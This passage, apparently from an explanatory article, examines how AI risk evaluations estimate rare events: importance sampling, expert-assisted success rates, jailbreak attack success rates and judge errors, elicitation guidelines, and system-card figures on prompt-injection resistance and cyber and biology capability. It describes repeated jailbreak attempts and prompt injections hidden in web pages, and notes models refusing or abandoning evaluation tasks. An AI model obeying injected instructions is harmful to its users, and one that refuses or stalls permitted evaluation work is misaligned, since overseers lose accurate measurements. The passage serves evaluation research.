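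The method assumes that the test queries resemble later queries and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day.

Measuring a very small elicitation probability by direct sampling is expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes importance sampling, which uses a deliberately unsafe version of the model to produce harmful responses more often and then corrects for the difference. The correction multiplies each harmful response by

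probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each of those is 10,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the real model is then 0.5/10,000, or 0.005%. Finding one by sampling the real model directly would take about 20,000 responses on average. But the estimate will be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harmful response that the real model would give.

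### Using an expert to estimate a low success rate

A task may be so hard that an AI agent never completes it in any practical number of attempts. Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate the agent's success rate on such tasks. In "expert best-of-N", a human expert guides the agent by choosing among its suggestions, and the evaluator then adjusts the result to account for that help. The milestone method divides the task into parts and combines the agent's success rates on them.

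*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* tests the milestone method and expert best-of-N. Their estimates vary less than a plain count of successes, but they are biased. Expert best-of-N severely underestimated the success rate on every task, which the paper attributes to a flaw in the correction factor. The milestone method underestimated it on many real tasks because its assumptions about how an agent completes them were too restrictive.

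A correction for expert help could underestimate how often an agent would succeed without it. Suppose an expert picks one of ten suggestions at each of ten steps, and the agent succeeds. If the evaluator assumes that only the chosen suggestion would have worked, the estimated success rate without help is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If three of the ten suggestions would have worked at every step, the true rate is 0.3^10, or about one in 170,000. A safety evaluation based on the lower figure would treat a rare ability as practically nonexistent, although an attacker who can recognize success might need only a few hundred thousand automated attempts.

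### What counts as a success

Forecasts of jailbreaking risk extrapolate a judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. Given enough attempts, a fallible judge will eventually mistake a harmless response for a harmful one, even if the request never produces a harmful answer. In one of the comparisons by Feng and Liu's group, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

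Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times each without changing the wording. They first counted a request as a success if at least one response contained no phrases from a list of refusals. By this rule, the attack success rate, the share of requests on which an attack succeeds, was 100%, but some of the responses without a refusal were incoherent or unrelated to the request. When a model judged how specific and convincing the responses were, the rate was 50%. With only one response per request, the rate was zero by either rule.

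Even the 50% figure may be too high, because Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to test their judge against. If a request counted as a success whenever the judge approved any of its 100 responses, a false positive rate of 0.7% per response would produce a success rate of about 50% without a single harmful answer. The experiment is good evidence that a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it again, but it doesn't reliably measure how much useful information an attacker would get.

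The scoring rule can also change which attack looks most dangerous. When Nguyen and colleagues looked only for refusal phrases, one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time across three models, the highest rate of eight attacks. With the model judge, the same attack succeeded 2.7% of the time, the lowest rate. They read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 just restated the request. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the order of two attacks, with one going from 32 points ahead of the other to 50 points behind.

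Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical study that compares a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate make sense to compare and the measurements are accurate. Both requirements depend on a threat model, which states what counts as success, which requests matter and what resources the attacker has.

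Their own experiment, with 100 harmful requests, measured success in three ways, which correspond to the three numbers at the start of this section. The first was the one-try rate, the average success of a single response. In the second, a separate scorer chose one response from many and the judge assessed only that one, which resembles an attacker with a fallible checker. The third was coverage as measured by the judge, with every response assessed and the request counted as a success if any passed.

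Chouldechova and colleagues also varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its responses are. The average one-try success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests changed a lot. These shifts affect how much repeated attempts can add, because a wider spread of success rates around the same average lowers coverage.

### What evaluators report

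To avoid underestimating a model, evaluators try to get the best performance they can from it, which is called elicitation. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, recommends measuring what the model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, because attackers may improve it with better prompts, tools or training.

METR's guidelines distinguish failures that reflect a lack of ability from "spurious" ones, such as software bugs and refusals. An evaluator should fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. The guidelines also caution that lucky guesses can inflate coverage, and they treat widely varying scores on the same task as a warning sign. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation using the guidelines when it published them.

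One of UK AISI's elicitation techniques is to generate several responses and choose the best one. How well this represents an attacker depends on who chooses. An evaluator who chooses with an answer key measures coverage, while one who has a novice choose from the same responses measures what that novice could select.

Mistakes in running the tests can matter as much as the choice of measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which researchers at UK AISI underestimated a model because it sometimes refused the task or stopped working on it. A scoring error led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on one set of tasks. More attempts would not reliably correct such errors, because a faulty scorer may reject the same correct answer every time.

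System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, use a mixture of measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a jailbreaking test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so its failure rate equals the attacker's coverage. These tests measure the model alone, without the additional safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

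OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, averaged over queries. In these attacks, a web page or document contains malicious instructions for the model. If every attack had the same 0.21% chance of working, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If a few attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed attack would never succeed. The average doesn't show which case applies.

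Cybersecurity results show why it helps to publish success rates for more than one number of attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four, so most of the tasks it failed at first were probably ones it could rarely solve.

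Other reports give only one of the two measures for each test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives an average success rate of 59%, up from 27%, on one set of cybersecurity scenarios. For another set, it gives only the number of challenges the model solved at least once, which was 20 of 22. Anthropic ran Claude models on 35 challenges from *Cybench*, a public cybersecurity benchmark, but reported only the average success rate on one attempt, which was 89% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each challenge, so it could also have calculated coverage for up to 30 attempts from the same data.

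The wording of a safety threshold can also make one measure more suitable than another. OpenAI considers a model's cybersecurity capability critical if, among other conditions, it "can" develop working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, but the definition doesn't include a success rate. Because an attacker can usually tell whether such an attack works, coverage at a stated cost would be a reasonable way to interpret "can".

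In biology, OpenAI instead counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% before this adjustment and 90% after it, compared with an expert baseline of 80%. The adjustment accounts for an attacker who gets past the refusals, but it doesn't measure whether the attacker could recognize or use a correct answer. OpenAI considers laboratory skill one of the main obstacles for novices and says further studies in real laboratories could change its assessment.

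Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a study of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help did not significantly change how many completed a core set of tasks. This is more direct evidence about what novices can do than any score on written questions, although newer models might help them more. The study doesn't isolate how well novices select correct answers, because a novice may fail after receiving a wrong answer, overlooking a correct one, or choosing the correct one and then making a mistake in the lab.
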